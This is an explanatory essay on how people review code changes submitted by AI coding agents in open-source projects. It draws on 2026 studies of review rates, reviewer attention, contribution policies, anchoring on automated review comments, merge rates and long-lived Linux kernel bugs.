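AI coding agents have given reviewers more to read. An agent usually submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can discuss before someone merges it into the project. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests written by agents in popular open-source projects. The table, calculated from the paper's counts, shows who left a recorded review.

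| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By both people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 4% |

On these figures, 84% of the pull requests had no recorded human review. The share that no person looked at is probably lower, because a maintainer can read a change and accept or reject it without commenting. But some of the pull requests with a recorded review may have received little checking. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) summarises earlier research which found that people often steer or supervise the agent rather than independently reviewing its code. Someone who has spent an hour telling an agent what to build may share its assumptions about what the code should do.

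When people do review AI-written code, they seem to take the task seriously. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 projects and found that human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion for AI-written code than for code written by humans. The extra rounds could mean that reviewers were more careful, that the code had more problems, or that the AI agents needed more explanation.

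*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) examined reviewers' behaviour more directly by tracking the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files with planted faults. Labels marked some of the code as AI-generated. Reviewers gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it, so the label evidently didn't make them less careful. However, each review lasted ten minutes at most and the participants knew that researchers were tracking their eyes, so a maintainer with 40 pull requests waiting may behave differently.

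Projects have started to write rules for AI-assisted contributions. According to *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), these rules generally allow AI assistance but require contributors to disclose it, involve a human and make someone accountable for the result. Research cited in the paper links such policies to more disclosure and more extensive reviews, but the policies may not be the cause, since projects that adopt them may already have had stricter maintainers. Naming an accountable person also has the same limits as any other signature.

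### When an automated reviewer comments first

Projects also use AI to review code, which makes the human reviewer a second checker who can see the first one's findings. In the experiment reported in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), reviewers who received an automated review concentrated mostly on the places it had commented on. Different reviewers of the same program also reported a narrower range of issues than they would have without the automated review.

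Raymond expected a crowd of reviewers to succeed because its members bring different tools and notice different things. If they all start from the same automated comments, they are more likely to miss the same flaws, and adding more reviewers helps less. A project could avoid this by having people review the code without seeing the automated comments.

Automated comments don't necessarily make people spend less time on a review. In July 2023 Google randomly chose about half of its developers to get AutoCommenter, a tool that comments automatically on coding practices. *AI-Assisted Assessment of Coding Practices in Modern Code Review* (2024) reports no significant change in how long reviews took, how much time developers actively spent on them, or how often authors and reviewers went back and forth. But the experiment didn't measure where reviewers looked, so they could have shifted their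 attention to the automated comments without spending less time overall.

Few projects seem ready to let automated reviewers decide. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that projects adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI agents and 56.5% of those made by people. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only AI agents had reviewed and 68.4% of those that only people had reviewed. Maintainers may spend their time on the pull requests that already look promising and leave the others to the software, so the difference in merge rates doesn't show that human review improved the code. A high merge rate also isn't evidence of safety, since a careless reviewer would merge everything.

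Interviews suggest that software engineers think about responsibility differently when the other reviewer is a language model. In *Engagement in Code Review* (2025), they described accountability among colleagues as partly shared, like a social contract that committed them to each other and to the quality of the code. With a language model, they said they had a personal duty to check its feedback and decide whether to use it.

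This resembles the finding that people took more blame for an imagined mistake when their partner was an AI. Feeling solely responsible may be an advantage, because the engineer can't assume that the other reviewer will answer for the result. But the engineers also lose the feeling that they owe a colleague a careful review. Interviews can't show which effect is stronger.

### Old flaws and new searchers

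Some flaws survive in open-source code for many years. Pebblebed (2026) traced bugs in the Linux kernel back to the changes that introduced them. Of the bugs fixed in 2024 and 2025, 60% were less than two years old, but 6.5% were more than ten years old. Linux has had far more contributors than OpenSSL had before Heartbleed, so even a large group of contributors evidently doesn't find every bug quickly.

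The kernel's developers may be getting faster at finding bugs. Pebblebed calculates that they found 69% of the bugs introduced in 2022 within a year, compared with none of those introduced in 2010. It credits automated testing and analysis tools as well as more people reviewing code. The 69% is probably too high, because it is based only on bugs that have already been found, and it will fall as more bugs from 2022 are discovered.

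In 2026, AI systems have also been finding flaws that had stood for years in widely used open-source code. Such a discovery shows that the flaw could be found and that no earlier review had led to a fix. It doesn't show that nobody had noticed the flaw, since an attacker may have found it and kept quiet. It also doesn't show that earlier reviewers loafed. Perhaps nobody had read those lines since someone wrote them, or several people had read them carefully but none knew that kind of flaw. The lines may also have been safe until a later change elsewhere made them dangerous.

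An AI system that searches for vulnerabilities also has a different job from a human reviewer. It can go through a whole program looking for nothing else, while a reviewer usually has limited time to decide whether one change works, fits the project and is safe. To compare them fairly, researchers would have to plant flaws in unfamiliar code, give people and the AI the same instructions, and count both the flaws found and the false alarms. They would also need to test people alone and in groups, because even if the AI did much better, they couldn't tell from that whether the human reviewers had relied on each other.
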